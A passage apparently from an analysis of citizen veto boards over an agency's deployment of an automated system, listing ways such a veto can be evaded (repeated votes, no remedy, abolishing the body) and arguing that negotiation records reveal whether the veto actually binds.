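- A refusal leads to another vote. With 70% of claimants opposed and a new panel of 60 each time, the two-thirds rule blocks the system in three votes out of three only 44% of the time. The agency therefore has a 56% chance of getting its way by asking three times. A refusal should stand for a fixed period unless the proposal changes substantially.
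- There is no remedy, so a deployment without consent leads to an apology or a critical report while the system keeps running.
- The question covers only safeguards and leaves no room for refusal.
- The deployer can abolish the body that holds the veto or cut its budget. Amsterdam discontinued its Participation Council as of 2024.

A veto can bind even if nobody has used it, since a deployer may drop or improve a proposal that it expects the board to refuse. Records of earlier negotiations are therefore more informative than a count of refusals. If they show that the agency shortened its investigations to win the board's consent, the veto was already working. If the agency has never changed a proposal and the board has never refused one, either the proposals were unusually good or the members didn't believe they could refuse.
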